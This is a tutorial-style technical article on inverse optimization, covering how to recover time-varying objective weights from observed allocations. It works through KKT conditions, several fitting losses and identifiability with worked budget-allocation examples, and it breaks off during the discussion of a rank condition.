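# Recovering time-varying preferences from observed allocations by inverse optimization

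## Allocations, objective weights and the inverse problem

Inverse optimization is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its decisions. The methods take a decision and the limits on it, and find a goal under which that decision would have been best. This reverses ordinary optimization, which finds the best decision for a given goal and set of limits. The agent might be a hospital dividing beds among wards, or a household spending its income. An outsider can often see the decision and its limits but not the trade-offs behind it, such as cost against fairness. Those trade-offs can also shift, slowly with demand or suddenly after a disruption, in which case the outsider has to infer a sequence of them.

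All of this depends on the strong assumption that the agent solved an optimization problem and the outsider knows everything about the problem except some numbers in its objective.

### The forward problem

Call the agent's own problem the forward problem. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, writes it for a sequence of periods t = 1, …, T. In period t the agent picks an allocation x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the amounts that go to n different uses, so as to

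minimize c_t(x; θ_t) subject to B_t x ≤ q_t and x ≥ 0.

Here c_t is a cost function, so anything the agent wants more of enters it with a minus sign. The vector θ_t holds the objective weights, which set how much each goal counts in that period. The vector q_t lists the available capacities, and the matrix B_t records how much of each capacity one unit of each use consumes. With a single shared budget, B_t is a row of ones and the total allocation may not exceed the budget. If a hospital rations intensive-care beds and general beds separately, B_t has two rows. The allocations that satisfy all these limits make up the agent's menu for the period.

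The observer sees the chosen x, B_t and q_t, but not θ_t. The observer also has to assume the form of c_t, which is easy to overlook. If the assumed form is wrong, the method will usually still produce weights, but they won't describe the agent's actual preferences.

### What an optimal allocation looks like

The gradient of the cost lists the rates at which the cost changes as each amount increases slightly. Without constraints, the gradient is zero at the minimum of a smooth cost function, since otherwise some small change would lower the cost. A constraint binds when the allocation sits exactly on it, as when the agent has spent the whole budget or given some use nothing. At a binding constraint, the gradient need not be zero, as long as the constraints block every direction that would lower the cost.

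We track this blocking by giving each constraint a multiplier, which is the value to the agent of relaxing that constraint slightly. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that the multiplier equals the rate at which the lowest attainable cost falls as the constraint is loosened, if that rate exists. A constraint that does not bind has a multiplier of zero, because an agent who already leaves capacity unused gains nothing from having more.

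The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, put these pieces together. The allocation must be on the menu. No multiplier may be negative. A multiplier must be zero wherever its constraint has slack, a requirement that goes by the name of complementary slackness. And the binding constraints, each scaled by its multiplier, must exactly balance the gradient of the cost; this last condition is stationarity. With λ for the multipliers on the capacities and μ for those on x ≥ 0, the four conditions read, in the same order:

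- B_t x ≤ q_t and x ≥ 0
- λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0
- λᵀ(B_t x − q_t) = 0 and μᵀx = 0
- ∇c_t(x; θ_t) + B_tᵀλ − μ = 0

If the cost is convex in x (roughly, its graph is bowl-shaped), then any allocation that satisfies the conditions for some choice of multipliers is optimal. The converse, that every optimal allocation has such multipliers, needs a regularity condition. The usual one is Slater's condition, which requires that some allocation satisfy every inequality strictly. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that for linear inequalities, such as B_t x ≤ q_t, equality is also allowed.

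When constraints are curved, an optimal decision can fail the KKT conditions. *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026), lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, gives the example of minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so it is optimal. But stationarity would require 1 + 2λ·0 = 0, which no multiplier λ satisfies. An observer who tested this decision against the KKT conditions would wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to optimize.

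Inverse optimization needs the equivalence in both directions. An observed decision restricts θ_t because every optimal allocation satisfies the conditions. Since every allocation that satisfies them is also optimal, the observed decision is optimal under any weights for which it meets the conditions.

### A budget of ten and three uses

A planner has a budget of 10 to divide over three uses and minimizes ½‖x‖² − θ·x. Written out, the cost is

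½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − θ₁x₁ − θ₂x₂ − θ₃x₃,

with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10 and no negative amounts. Let the weights be θ = (6, 5, 2).

Entry i of the gradient is x_i − θ_i. Its negative, θ_i − x_i, is the value per unit to the planner of allocating slightly more to use i. That value is θ_i when the use has nothing and falls by one with each unit it receives. A small first allocation is therefore worth about 6 per unit in use 1 but only 2 per unit in use 3.

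Without a budget limit, the planner would increase the allocation to each use until its marginal value fell to zero, giving (6, 5, 2). This allocation costs 13, which is 3 over budget, so the budget constraint binds.

Suppose for the moment that every use gets something. Then the multipliers on x ≥ 0 are all zero and stationarity becomes

x_i − θ_i + λ = 0, or x_i = θ_i − λ.

The planner subtracts the same number, λ, from every weight. The three amounts sum to 13 − 3λ, which must equal 10, so λ = 1 and the allocation is (5, 4, 1). All three amounts are positive, as assumed, and λ is not negative, so the KKT conditions hold. Because the cost is convex, this allocation is optimal.

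The cost at (5, 4, 1) is 21 − 52 = −31. Moving one unit from use 1 to use 2 gives (4, 5, 1) and raises the cost to −30. At the optimum, a small increase in any use lowers the cost at the same rate, because 6 − 5, 5 − 4 and 2 − 1 all equal 1. This common rate is the multiplier, or shadow price, of the budget. Raising the budget from 10 to 10.1 lowers the minimum cost by about 0.098, just under 1 per unit of budget. The multiplier reaches zero at a budget of 13, and the planner leaves any money beyond that unspent.

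If the budget were 5, the same calculation would give λ = 8/3 and a third amount of −2/3, which the planner can't choose, so use 3 gets nothing. The other two weights sum to 11, and 11 − 2λ = 5 gives λ = 3 and the allocation (3, 2, 0). At this allocation, the marginal value of spending is 2 on use 3 and 3 on each of the other uses. The difference of 1 is the multiplier on the constraint x₃ ≥ 0.

The general rule is to subtract the same number from every weight and replace negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the amounts add up to the budget. TTIC derives this rule for finding the point nearest to a given one among nonnegative vectors that sum to 1. The planner also picks the point on the menu closest to θ, because ½‖x‖² − θ·x differs from ½‖x − θ‖² only by a constant.

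### Running the problem backwards

An observer knows the form of the planner's objective but not the planner's priorities. The observer sees the allocation (5, 4, 1) and the budget of 10. What can the observer conclude about θ?

The stationarity condition still gives θ_i = x_i + λ for each use. In the forward problem, λ is calculated from the weights, but here the observer knows neither, and more than one pair of θ and λ may fit the allocations. Cha counts these unobserved multipliers among the main reasons the inverse problem is harder than the forward one. Another is that there is usually no explicit formula for the weights in terms of the allocations, and the optimality conditions define them only implicitly.

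Whether the weights "can be recovered" is three questions, which Cha treats separately.

One question is whether the decisions determine the weights, even with perfect data. The weights consistent with the observed decisions form the identified set. Often, some multiplicity in this set is harmless. For instance, doubling every weight may not change any choice. A normalization, such as requiring the weights to sum to one, then picks one representative. If the identified set contains a single point after normalization, the weights are identifiable.

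Weights can be identifiable and still be nearly useless as estimates if the problem is poorly conditioned, meaning that small errors in the recorded allocation cause large errors in the estimated weights. Suppose an allocation rises by 0.01 whenever a certain weight rises by 1. An exact record of the allocation determines the weight, but an error of 0.1 in the record puts the estimate off by 10.

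The remaining question is whether an estimate can follow weights that change over time. An estimator that averages over a long past will lag behind a change, while one that uses only the latest decision will treat every error as a change. Cha points out that inverting each period separately can produce a path that jumps wildly, even if the weights are identifiable in every period. A better updating rule cannot fix a failure of identifiability, because it cannot extract information that the decisions don't contain.

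### Where the problem came from

Economists studied a version of the inverse problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a consistency condition on purchases. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B, and a consistent shopper should not reveal the opposite elsewhere. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which appeared in a journal in 1967, studied how to construct a utility function from a finite record of spending. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state what is now called Afriat's theorem. A continuous and increasing utility function can account for a record exactly when the record has no cycle of revealed preferences containing a strict link. A link is strict when the rejected bundle was cheaper than the one bought.

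Suppose a shopper faces prices (2, 1) for two goods and buys (4, 1) for 9, when (1, 4) would have cost 6. Later the prices are (1, 2), and the shopper buys (1, 4) for 9, when (4, 1) would have cost 6. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought over the other, so no fixed utility function of this kind fits both. The shopper's tastes may have changed between the purchases, and drifting weights allow for that.

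Revealed preference and inverse optimization both start with known menus, observed choices and a hidden objective. Afriat's theorem assumes almost nothing about the form of the utility function, while inverse optimization typically fixes the form and estimates its parameters. This gives more precise answers, but their accuracy depends on how well the chosen form matches the true objective.

In operations research, the problem arose in traffic planning and seismology. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, considered planners who estimate what each stretch of road costs a driver in time or money. Drivers take the route they think is shortest, but they judge the costs differently from the planners. The task is to change the planners' estimates as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, until the routes that drivers actually use are the shortest.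 In one illustration, an observed route costs 31 on the prior estimates while another route between the same points costs 13, so the driver must be using different costs. In the seismic version, waves travel through cells of rock, and the unknown costs are the times a wave takes to cross each cell.

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, developed this into a general theory. Given a cost vector c and a feasible decision x⁰, they looked for the vector d closest to c under which x⁰ is optimal. They proved that if the forward problem is a linear program (linear cost, linear constraints), the inverse problem is too when closeness is measured by the weighted sum of the absolute changes or by the largest weighted change. Linear programming methods can therefore solve both problems.

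One application of inverse optimization involves no hidden preferences. A traffic planner who knows how drivers choose routes looks for the smallest tolls that would lead drivers' own choices to produce the best overall traffic pattern. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their survey of the field, *Inverse Optimization*, class this as a design problem and separate it from estimation, where the weights already exist and the observer tries to find them.

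When the record of decisions is long, there may be no weights that make every decision exactly optimal. In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd took many decisions made under different known conditions, let each satisfy the KKT conditions only approximately, and chose the objective that kept the violations small overall. They tested the method on 200 simulated decisions by a consumer buying five products. The fitted utility function was quadratic and the true one was not, yet the relative error was 5.4% on those decisions and 6% on new ones. Because an objective of the wrong form can predict this well, good predictions do not show that the recovered weights are correct.

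Chan and colleagues call methods of this sort "data-driven" and those that require a perfect fit "classical". Much of the work on both treats the weights as fixed over the whole record. Cha's framework gives each period its own weight vector θ_t, so there are as many unknown vectors as observed decisions.

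## How observed decisions are turned into estimated weights

Suppose for now that the weights stay the same throughout the record, so that a single vector θ has to account for all N decisions. The observer sees only these decisions, and so cannot test a candidate θ by comparing the costs it implies with the agent's actual costs. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) adds that no amount of such data could reveal the costs, because any strictly increasing transformation of an objective leads to the same choices.

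The observer uses a loss to score how badly each candidate θ explains the decisions. The loss should be zero when the observed decision x̂ is optimal under θ and positive when it is not. The estimate is the θ with the lowest average loss over the record. If some θ makes every decision optimal, it minimizes any loss of this kind. Otherwise, different losses generally give different estimates, and some losses are much harder to minimize than others.

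The planner with a budget of 10 has true weights (6, 5, 2) and an observed allocation of (5, 4, 1). The candidate θ = (6, 6, 1) gives too much weight to use 2 and too little to use 3. Its entries sum to 13, which is 3 over the budget, so subtracting 1 from each gives the predicted allocation, (5, 5, 0).

### Exact fits close to a prior guess

Ahuja and Orlin insist on a perfect fit and, among the weights that achieve it, take those closest to a prior guess θ⁰. For a linear cost θ·x and the constraints Bx ≤ q and x ≥ 0, the problem is to

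minimize Σ|θ_i − θ⁰_i| subject to θ + Bᵀλ − μ = 0, λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0,

with λ_j = 0 for every capacity that has slack and μ_i = 0 for every use that receives something.

This is a linear program because x̂ is already known. Complementary slackness normally requires the product of two unknowns, a multiplier and the slack in its constraint, to be zero. Here the slack is known, so the condition only fixes some multipliers at zero, and the remaining conditions are linear in θ, λ and μ. We can also replace each absolute value |θ_i − θ⁰_i| with a new variable s_i, constrained to be at least θ_i − θ⁰_i and at least θ⁰_i − θ_i.

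The planner's cost has a quadratic term, but its gradient, x̂ − θ, is still linear in the weights, so the same method works. Every use receives something, so the weights that fit exactly are (5 + λ, 4 + λ, 1 + λ) with λ ≥ 0. The changes from the prior guess of (6, 6, 1) are λ − 1, λ − 2 and λ. The sum of their absolute values is smallest at λ = 1, which gives estimated weights of (6, 5, 2).

These match the true weights only by luck. The sum is smallest when λ is the median of the differences between the prior guess and the allocation. Here the differences are 1, 2 and 0, and their median, 1, happens to equal the true multiplier. A prior guess of (7, 7, 2) would have produced weights of (7, 6, 3), which explain the allocation equally well. When several sets of weights explain a decision, the prior guess determines which one is chosen.

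### Relaxing the optimality conditions

If no weights fit every decision, the observer can let the decisions violate the KKT conditions and keep the violations small, as Keshavarz and colleagues do. One version of their KKT residual is

min over λ ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0 of ‖∇c(x̂; θ) + Bᵀλ − μ‖² + Σ_j (λ_j(q − Bx̂)_j)² + Σ_i (μ_i x̂_i)².

The first term measures violations of stationarity, and the other two measure violations of complementary slackness. Chan and colleagues sum norms instead of squares, and Cha adds a term for allocations that exceed a capacity. Since x̂ is data, the expressions inside the squares are linear in the multipliers. If the gradient is linear in the weights θ, these expressions are too, and the observer can then fit θ and all the multipliers together in one convex problem.

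For the candidate (6, 6, 1), the gradient at (5, 4, 1) is (−1, −2, 0). If slackness holds exactly, μ = 0 and the best multiplier on the budget is λ = 1, which leaves (0, −1, 1) and a residual of 2. But the formula penalizes violations of slackness without forbidding them, so a fit can lower the residual to about 1.4 by putting a positive multiplier on x₃ ≥ 0, even though x₃ is 1. The score thus depends on how heavily the observer penalizes each kind of violation, and the problem doesn't determine how heavy those penalties should be. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also find this loss harder to interpret than one measured in costs or in decisions.

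Cha removes the multipliers altogether by projecting the gradient. At an optimum, the gradient is a combination of the directions in which the binding constraints push back. Put those directions into the rows of a matrix N, assume that none is redundant, and define

P = I − Nᵀ(NNᵀ)⁻¹N.

Multiplying a vector by P removes its component in the row space of N. Since PNᵀ = 0, multiplying the stationarity condition by P eliminates the multipliers and leaves P∇c(x̂; θ) = 0, an equation in θ alone. The loss is the squared length of P∇c(x̂; θ).

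When only the budget constraint binds, N is a row of ones, so projecting the gradient subtracts its average from each entry. The average of (−1, −2, 0) is −1, so the projected gradient is (0, −1, 1) and the loss is 2. This loss matches the residual with μ = 0 because the residual is smallest when −λ equals the average.

The drawback of this simplification is that the projection discards the sign of λ. For example, if θ = (4, 3, 0), the gradient at (5, 4, 1) is (1, 1, 1), which projects to zero, yet a planner with these weights would spend only 7 of the 10. Stationarity would need λ = −1, but multipliers can't be negative. Cha therefore proves only that a zero KKT residual implies a zero projected gradient, not the converse. An observer who uses this loss should recover λ afterwards and check its sign.

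Cha's projector also contains every row of B_t, even when the capacity doesn't bind. Suppose the budget is 15 and a planner with weights (6, 5, 2) spends 13. The candidate (7, 6, 3) gives the gradient (−1, −1, −1), and projecting out the budget row reduces it to zero, even though a planner with those weights would have spent all 15. Building N from only the binding constraints avoids this mistake. N then also needs a row for each use that receives nothing, as Cha notes.

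### Losses measured in cost

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues propose the suboptimality loss, which is the amount the agent would have lost by choosing x̂ if θ were right:

c(x̂; θ) − min over x on the menu of c(x; θ).

Under the candidate (6, 6, 1), the observed allocation has an objective value of 21 − 55 = −34 and the predicted one has an objective value of 25 − 60 = −35, so the loss is 1.

This loss is convex in θ if the cost is linear in θ, even with an added known term such as ½‖x‖². The loss equals the largest value of c(x̂; θ) − c(x; θ) over all x in the menu. Each difference is affine in θ, and the maximum of affine functions is convex.

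The slope of the loss is also easy to find. For the planner, it is the predicted allocation minus the observed one, here (0, 1, −1), so the observer should lower θ₂ and raise θ₃. Changing each by 1 happens to give (6, 5, 2), where the loss is zero. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses these slopes. Each step draws one decision at random from the record and solves the forward problem for it, so the work per step does not grow with N. The forward problem can be solved approximately, but the errors weaken the algorithm's guarantee.

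Chan and colleagues also describe a relative version, which divides the observed cost by the lowest cost, subtracts 1, and takes the absolute value. For the candidate it is 1/35, or about 2.9%. Percentages are easier to compare across decisions of different sizes, but adding a constant to the planner's cost changes the percentage without changing any choice.

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2015) used only the slope of the cost at the observed decision. For a convex cost, x̂ is optimal exactly when no move to another allocation on the menu lowers the cost to first order, a condition known as a variational inequality. The loss is the largest violation of it:

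max over x on the menu of ∇c(x̂; θ)·(x̂ − x).

Under the candidate, more spending at (5, 4, 1) is worth 1, 2 and 0 per unit in the three uses. By the linear approximation, the best choice is therefore to move the whole budget to use 2, for an apparent gain of 20 − 13 = 7. But each extra unit in use 2 is worth less than the one before, so moving to (0, 10, 0) raises the objective, which the planner minimizes, from −34 to −10.

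The advantage is in the computation. The inner maximization is linear in x, and linear programming duality turns it into a minimization:

min over λ ≥ 0 of ∇c(x̂; θ)·x̂ + q·λ, subject to ∇c(x̂; θ) + Bᵀλ ≥ 0.

In the example, λ must be at least 2, and λ = 2 gives −13 + 10·2 = 7, as before. The observer can now minimize over θ and λ together without solving the forward problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that, unlike the suboptimality loss, this loss also stays manageable when several agents respond to one another's decisions.

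### Distance between decisions

An observer who wants to predict allocations may prefer to measure the error in allocations. The squared decision distance is

min over x in X*(θ) of ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where X*(θ) is the set of allocations that are optimal under θ. The candidate predicts (5, 5, 0) and the planner chose (5, 4, 1), so the loss is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, for convex costs, the variational-inequality gap is at least the suboptimality loss, which is at least γ/2 times the squared decision distance. Here γ measures the curvature of the cost. For the planner, γ equals 1 and the three quantities are 7, 1 and 1. With enough curvature, a low suboptimality loss therefore implies that the predicted decisions are close to the observed ones. If the cost is linear, γ is zero and the bound does not limit the decision distance, while the gap and the suboptimality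 loss become identical.

Fitting θ to N decisions by their distance is a two-level problem:

minimize over θ and x₁, …, x_N the sum Σ‖x̂_i − x_i‖², where each x_i must minimize c_i(x; θ) over its own menu.

Each prediction is itself the solution of an optimization problem, and the way it changes with θ can make the outer problem hard to solve. For example, when θ₁ = 6 and θ₂ = 5, the predicted allocation is (5.5, 4.5, 0) for every θ₃ of 0.5 or less, so its squared distance from the observed allocation stays at 1.5. A search that starts in this range has no slope to follow, although the loss drops to zero at θ₃ = 2. The suboptimality loss over the same range is 1.25 − θ₃, which falls as θ₃ increases and so moves the search in the right direction.

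If the planner's cost were linear, −θ·x, the loss would jump at some weights, because the planner would give the whole budget to the use with the largest weight. For an observed allocation of (6, 4, 0), with θ₁ and θ₂ both above θ₃, the squared distance is 32 if θ₁ is slightly larger than θ₂ and 72 if it is slightly smaller. If they are equal, every split between uses 1 and 2 is optimal, so the distance is zero.

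Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that minimizing the decision distance is NP-hard even when the forward problem is convex, so no known method solves all such cases efficiently. Their proof uses an agent who matches a number to a product of three unknown weights, so it doesn't directly cover objectives that are linear in the weights. But they add that linear forward problems lead to quadratic two-level problems, which are also NP-hard in general. Some cases are easy, such as when the agent always chooses θ + u for a known u. The best estimate of θ is then the average of the observed decisions minus u.

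A standard way to solve the two-level problem is to replace each inner problem by its KKT conditions. The predicted x is now unknown, so complementary slackness really does multiply two unknowns. Binary variables remove the product. For each capacity j, introduce z_j, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M, and require

λ_j ≤ M z_j and (q − Bx)_j ≤ M(1 − z_j).

Capacity j must bind if z_j = 1, and its multiplier must be zero if z_j = 0. The constraints x ≥ 0 are handled the same way. When the gradient is jointly linear in x and θ, as the planner's is, all the constraints are now linear and only the squared distance is nonlinear. If unknown weights multiplied x, the constraints would still contain products of those weights and x.

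The planner needs four binary variables per decision, one for the budget and one for each use, so a record of 100 decisions needs 400. Solvers can handle many such problems, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Setting M too small excludes correct solutions, and setting it too large slows the solver.

Aswani and colleagues avoid the products by using lower bounds on the agent's lowest cost. Each λ ≥ 0 gives one such bound, the smallest value of c(x; θ) + λ·(Bx − q) over all x ≥ 0. If an allocation on the menu has a cost equal to one of these bounds, it is optimal. With θ fixed, this condition gives a convex problem in x and λ, so the observer can solve it for each θ on a grid and keep the best θ. The grid limits the method to about four or five unknown weights.

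The table compares the losses for known menus and a cost that is linear in θ apart from known terms.

| Loss | Value for θ = (6, 6, 1) | Convex in θ | Work to fit N decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT residual, slackness enforced | 2 | yes | one convex problem with multipliers for each decision |
| Squared projected gradient | 2 | yes | least squares |
| Suboptimality | 1 | yes | repeated forward problems |
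| Variational-inequality gap | 7 | yes | one convex problem with multipliers for each decision |
| Squared decision distance | 2 | no | a two-level problem |

The values are in different units, so the gap's value of 7 does not make it a stricter test than the others. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues regard decision distance as the quantity the observer cares about and the convex losses as practical substitutes for it. They compare this to classification, where programs usually minimize a smoother convex penalty instead of counting errors. But Aswani and colleagues prove that when decisions are noisy, the KKT residual and the variational-inequality gap can lead to wrong weights no matter how long the record is.

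### Ruling out zero weights

Suppose the cost is linear in θ and has no known term, as in θ·x. Setting θ = 0 makes the cost zero everywhere. Every allocation on the menu is then optimal, so all five losses are zero for any record.

Excluding only θ = 0 would not help. Halving θ halves the suboptimality loss, so the observer could always reduce the loss by shrinking the weights, even if they fit badly.

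The known term ½‖x‖² in the planner's cost prevents this because it does not shrink with θ. A planner with zero weights would spend nothing, so the suboptimality loss of (5, 4, 1) at θ = 0 is 21. The known term also sets the unit for the estimated weights. A planner who minimized ‖x‖² − θ·x would choose as if the cost were ½‖x‖² − (θ/2)·x, so an observer who assumed the coefficient ½ would recover half the true weights.

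Without a known term, the observer has to normalize the weights. If more of any goal can only raise the value being minimized, the observer can require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. These weights form a convex set, which keeps the fitting problem convex. If their signs are unknown, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest fixing the largest absolute weight at one. The allowed weights then form the surface of a cube, which isn't convex, but each of its 2n faces is. The observer can solve one convex problem per face, or six for three weights, and keep the best answer. If the fit is exact, the choice of normalization only rescales θ. Otherwise it can change which weights fit best, because it determines how much each candidate is scaled down before the comparison.

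Using a prior guess does not reliably prevent an estimate of zero. Suppose the planner minimizes −θ·x and spends all the money on the first use, while the prior guess is (−2, 1, 1). Among the weights that explain this choice, those closest to the guess in Euclidean distance are all zero.

Normalization can still leave many weights that fit exactly. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues choose among them with what they call the incenter. For a cost θ·x, each alternative the agent passed up rules out some directions for θ, and the remaining directions form a cone. The incenter is the direction inside the cone that makes the largest angle with its nearest boundary. If the cone has an interior, they find it by solving

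minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θ·(x − x̂) ≥ ‖x − x̂‖ for every alternative x on the menu.

The chosen option must now beat each alternative by a margin equal to the distance between them. Zero weights cannot satisfy this requirement, so the problem needs no separate normalization and is convex.

For instance, an agent who dislikes both price and delay chooses the (price, delay) option (2, 2) over (5, 1) and (1, 3). If θ₁ is the weight on price and θ₂ the weight on delay, the choice implies that θ₂ lies between θ₁ and 3θ₁. The margins require 3θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ √10 and θ₂ − θ₁ ≥ √2, and the shortest vector that meets both is about (2.29, 3.70). Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are about (0.38, 0.62).

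Each boundary of the cone comes from an observed comparison, so the incenter is the estimate that stays consistent with the data under the largest disturbance to them. Besbes and colleagues had earlier proposed the circumcenter, which minimizes the greatest possible distance between the estimate and the true weights. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that even computing this greatest distance for a given estimate is NP-hard. A weakness of the incenter is that angles depend on units, so recording delay in hours instead of days would change the estimated trade-off.

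When no nonzero weights explain the whole record, the margin can go into the loss instead. The augmented suboptimality loss is

max over x on the menu of c(x̂; θ) − c(x; θ) + d(x̂, x),

where d is a distance chosen by the observer. At θ = 0 it equals the distance to the farthest alternative, √10 in the example, so zero weights no longer score perfectly. At (2.29, 3.70) it is zero.

### Decisions in whole units

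If the agent can choose only whole units, such as clinics to open, the KKT conditions no longer certify that a decision is optimal. The observer can still require the objective value of x̂ to be no higher than that of any alternative, which gives one linear inequality in θ per alternative if the objective is linear in θ. However, there are 286 ways to allocate up to 10 units over three uses, and 184,756 ways over ten. Chan and colleagues describe a method by Wang (2009) that adds the inequalities only as needed. It fits θ to a few alternatives, solves the forward problem under that θ, adds any allocation with a lower objective value than x̂, and repeats until there is none. Each round may require solving a hard integer problem, though Chan and colleagues report later work in which alternatives close to x̂ were often enough. The suboptimality loss and its augmented version still apply unchanged,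 since computing them requires only a way to search the menu. For decisions that mix whole and divisible amounts, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use duality for the divisible part and list the possible values of the rest, so their problem also grows with the number of whole-unit combinations.

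## When a single decision determines the weights

Weights that explain a decision perfectly may still be wrong, because other weights may explain it just as well. All of these weights score zero on every loss in the previous section, so improving the fitting method can't distinguish them. How many weights explain the decision depends on the form of the objective and on which constraints bind. For now, we assume that the observer has one decision, recorded exactly, from an agent who optimizes exactly.

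### Identified sets

For a decision x̂ from a known menu, the identified set is

Θ(x̂) = {θ : c(x̂; θ) ≤ c(x; θ) for every x on the menu}.

The weights are globally identifiable if, after normalization, only one weight vector makes the observed decision optimal. They are locally identifiable if no other vector within some small distance of the true weights does so, though vectors farther away may. For example, an agent who minimizes ½(x − θ²)² and picks x = 4 has θ = 2 or θ = −2. Each value is locally identifiable, but the observer can't tell which one is right.

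Local identifiability implies global identifiability when the cost is linear in θ apart from known terms, as the planner's is, and the normalization preserves convexity. Each alternative x then gives one linear inequality in θ, so the weights that satisfy all the inequalities and the normalization form a convex set. If this set contains two points, it contains the whole segment between them, so neither point is isolated.

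### Linear objectives

Suppose an agent chooses two amounts to maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and the menu is

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

This menu has four corners: (0, 0), (2, 0), (4/3, 4/3) and (0, 2). The agent chooses (4/3, 4/3), where both capacity constraints bind.

The chosen allocation is worth 4/3 under any weights, since the two amounts are equal and the weights sum to one. The corner (2, 0) is worth 2w₁, so w₁ can be at most 2/3. The corner (0, 2) is worth 2w₂, so w₂ can also be at most 2/3, and w₁ must be at least 1/3. The corner (0, 0) is worth nothing, so it adds no information. These comparisons are enough because a linear objective on a bounded menu always has an optimum at a corner. The observer learns only that w₁ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so an agent who puts 35% of the weight on the first use can make the same choice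 as one who puts 65% on it.

The KKT conditions give the same answer. At (4/3, 4/3) they require

(w₁, w₂) = λ₁(1, 2) + λ₂(2, 1), with λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0.

Without the normalization, these combinations fill a cone, here a wedge with its tip at zero and its sides along (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the weights must sum to one, then λ₁ + λ₂ = 1/3 and w₁ = 1/3 + λ₂, which again runs from 1/3 to 2/3. The complementary-slackness conditions that Ahuja and Orlin used give such a cone for every linear program, with one generating direction for each binding constraint.

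In *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, Bodur, Chan and Zhu describe the cone in terms of the rejected alternatives. Each alternative rules out half of all weight vectors, and which half depends only on the direction from the chosen allocation to the alternative. Many alternatives are therefore redundant. In their two-dimensional illustration, two of seven corners are enough to determine the cone.

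A different choice from the menu could have determined the weights exactly. Suppose the agent had chosen (1.6, 0.8), which lies on the edge between (4/3, 4/3) and (2, 0). Only the constraint 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 binds there, so the weights must be proportional to (2, 1), which gives w₁ = 2/3. But an agent with these weights is indifferent between all the allocations on that edge.

This trade-off is general. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that a decision is the only optimum of a linear problem exactly when the weights lie strictly inside its cone. With two or more uses, the weights can then move slightly in any direction without changing the decision. They also prove that if the menu is bounded and the weights come from a continuous distribution, the optimum is a single corner with probability one. Decisions like (1.6, 0.8) should therefore almost never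 occur, and an observer who sees one has reason to doubt that the objective is linear.

No constraint binds at (1, 1), and Bodur and colleagues note that such a decision is optimal only under zero weights. But if the agent can choose only whole units, choosing (1, 1) determines the weights. It is worth w₁ + w₂ = 1, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) are worth 2w₁ and 2w₂. Neither alternative can be worth more than 1 if (1, 1) is optimal, so both weights must be 1/2. An observer who treated the amounts as divisible would wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to optimize.

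A choice from a different menu could narrow the cone of possible weights, but repeating the same choice can't, because the cone depends only on the decision and the menu. Ahmadi and colleagues tested this on random linear problems with 10, 20 and 50 variables, using up to 10,000 noisy records of a single decision. Their estimated weights lay in the correct cone in at least 95% of the problems in every setting. But the median cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights was only 0.07 to 0.23, where 1 means the same direction, and more records did not raise it.

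A Bayesian estimate doesn't avoid the problem either. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) normalizes the weights to unit length and puts a prior on them. In one of its two models, errors enter only when the observer records the decision, so the likelihood depends on the weights only through the optimal decision. All weights strictly inside one cone then have the same likelihood. Their relative probabilities therefore stay as they were in the prior, however often the agent faces that menu.

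Sometimes a single decision determines the weights only because of how they are normalized. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of an agent who minimizes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, and who chooses (0, 0). The weights that make this choice optimal form the cone between (1, 0) and (1, −1). If the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, only (1, 0) remains, because x₂ has no lower bound and the agent could lower the objective without limit if the weight on x₂ were positive. Without the assumption about signs, many candidates would remain.

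### Curved objectives and the rank condition

With a linear objective, the weights can change a lot without changing the decision. A curved objective can make the decision respond to every small change in the weights. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, contrast linear programs with an agent who faces no constraints and minimizes ½xᵀQx − θ·x, where Q is known and positive definite. The gradient, Qx − θ, is zero at the optimal decision x̂, so θ = Qx̂ and one decision determines all the weights.

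Binding constraints hide some of this information, because each brings an unknown multiplier. Cha first gives a local result. If different weights near the true ones always produce different projected gradients, then no other weights near the true ones explain the decision. That assumption is close to the conclusion, and it is hard to check directly. Cha therefore adds a condition on the rank of a matrix, for costs whose gradient at the observed decision has the form

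∇c(x̂; θ) = Aθ + b.

Here A is a known matrix with a row for each of the n uses and a column for each of the p weights, and b is a known vector. As before, N holds the constraint rows, with redundant ones removed, and P is the projection that removes any component along them. The weights are unique if PA has full column rank, meaning that PAd = 0 only when d = 0.

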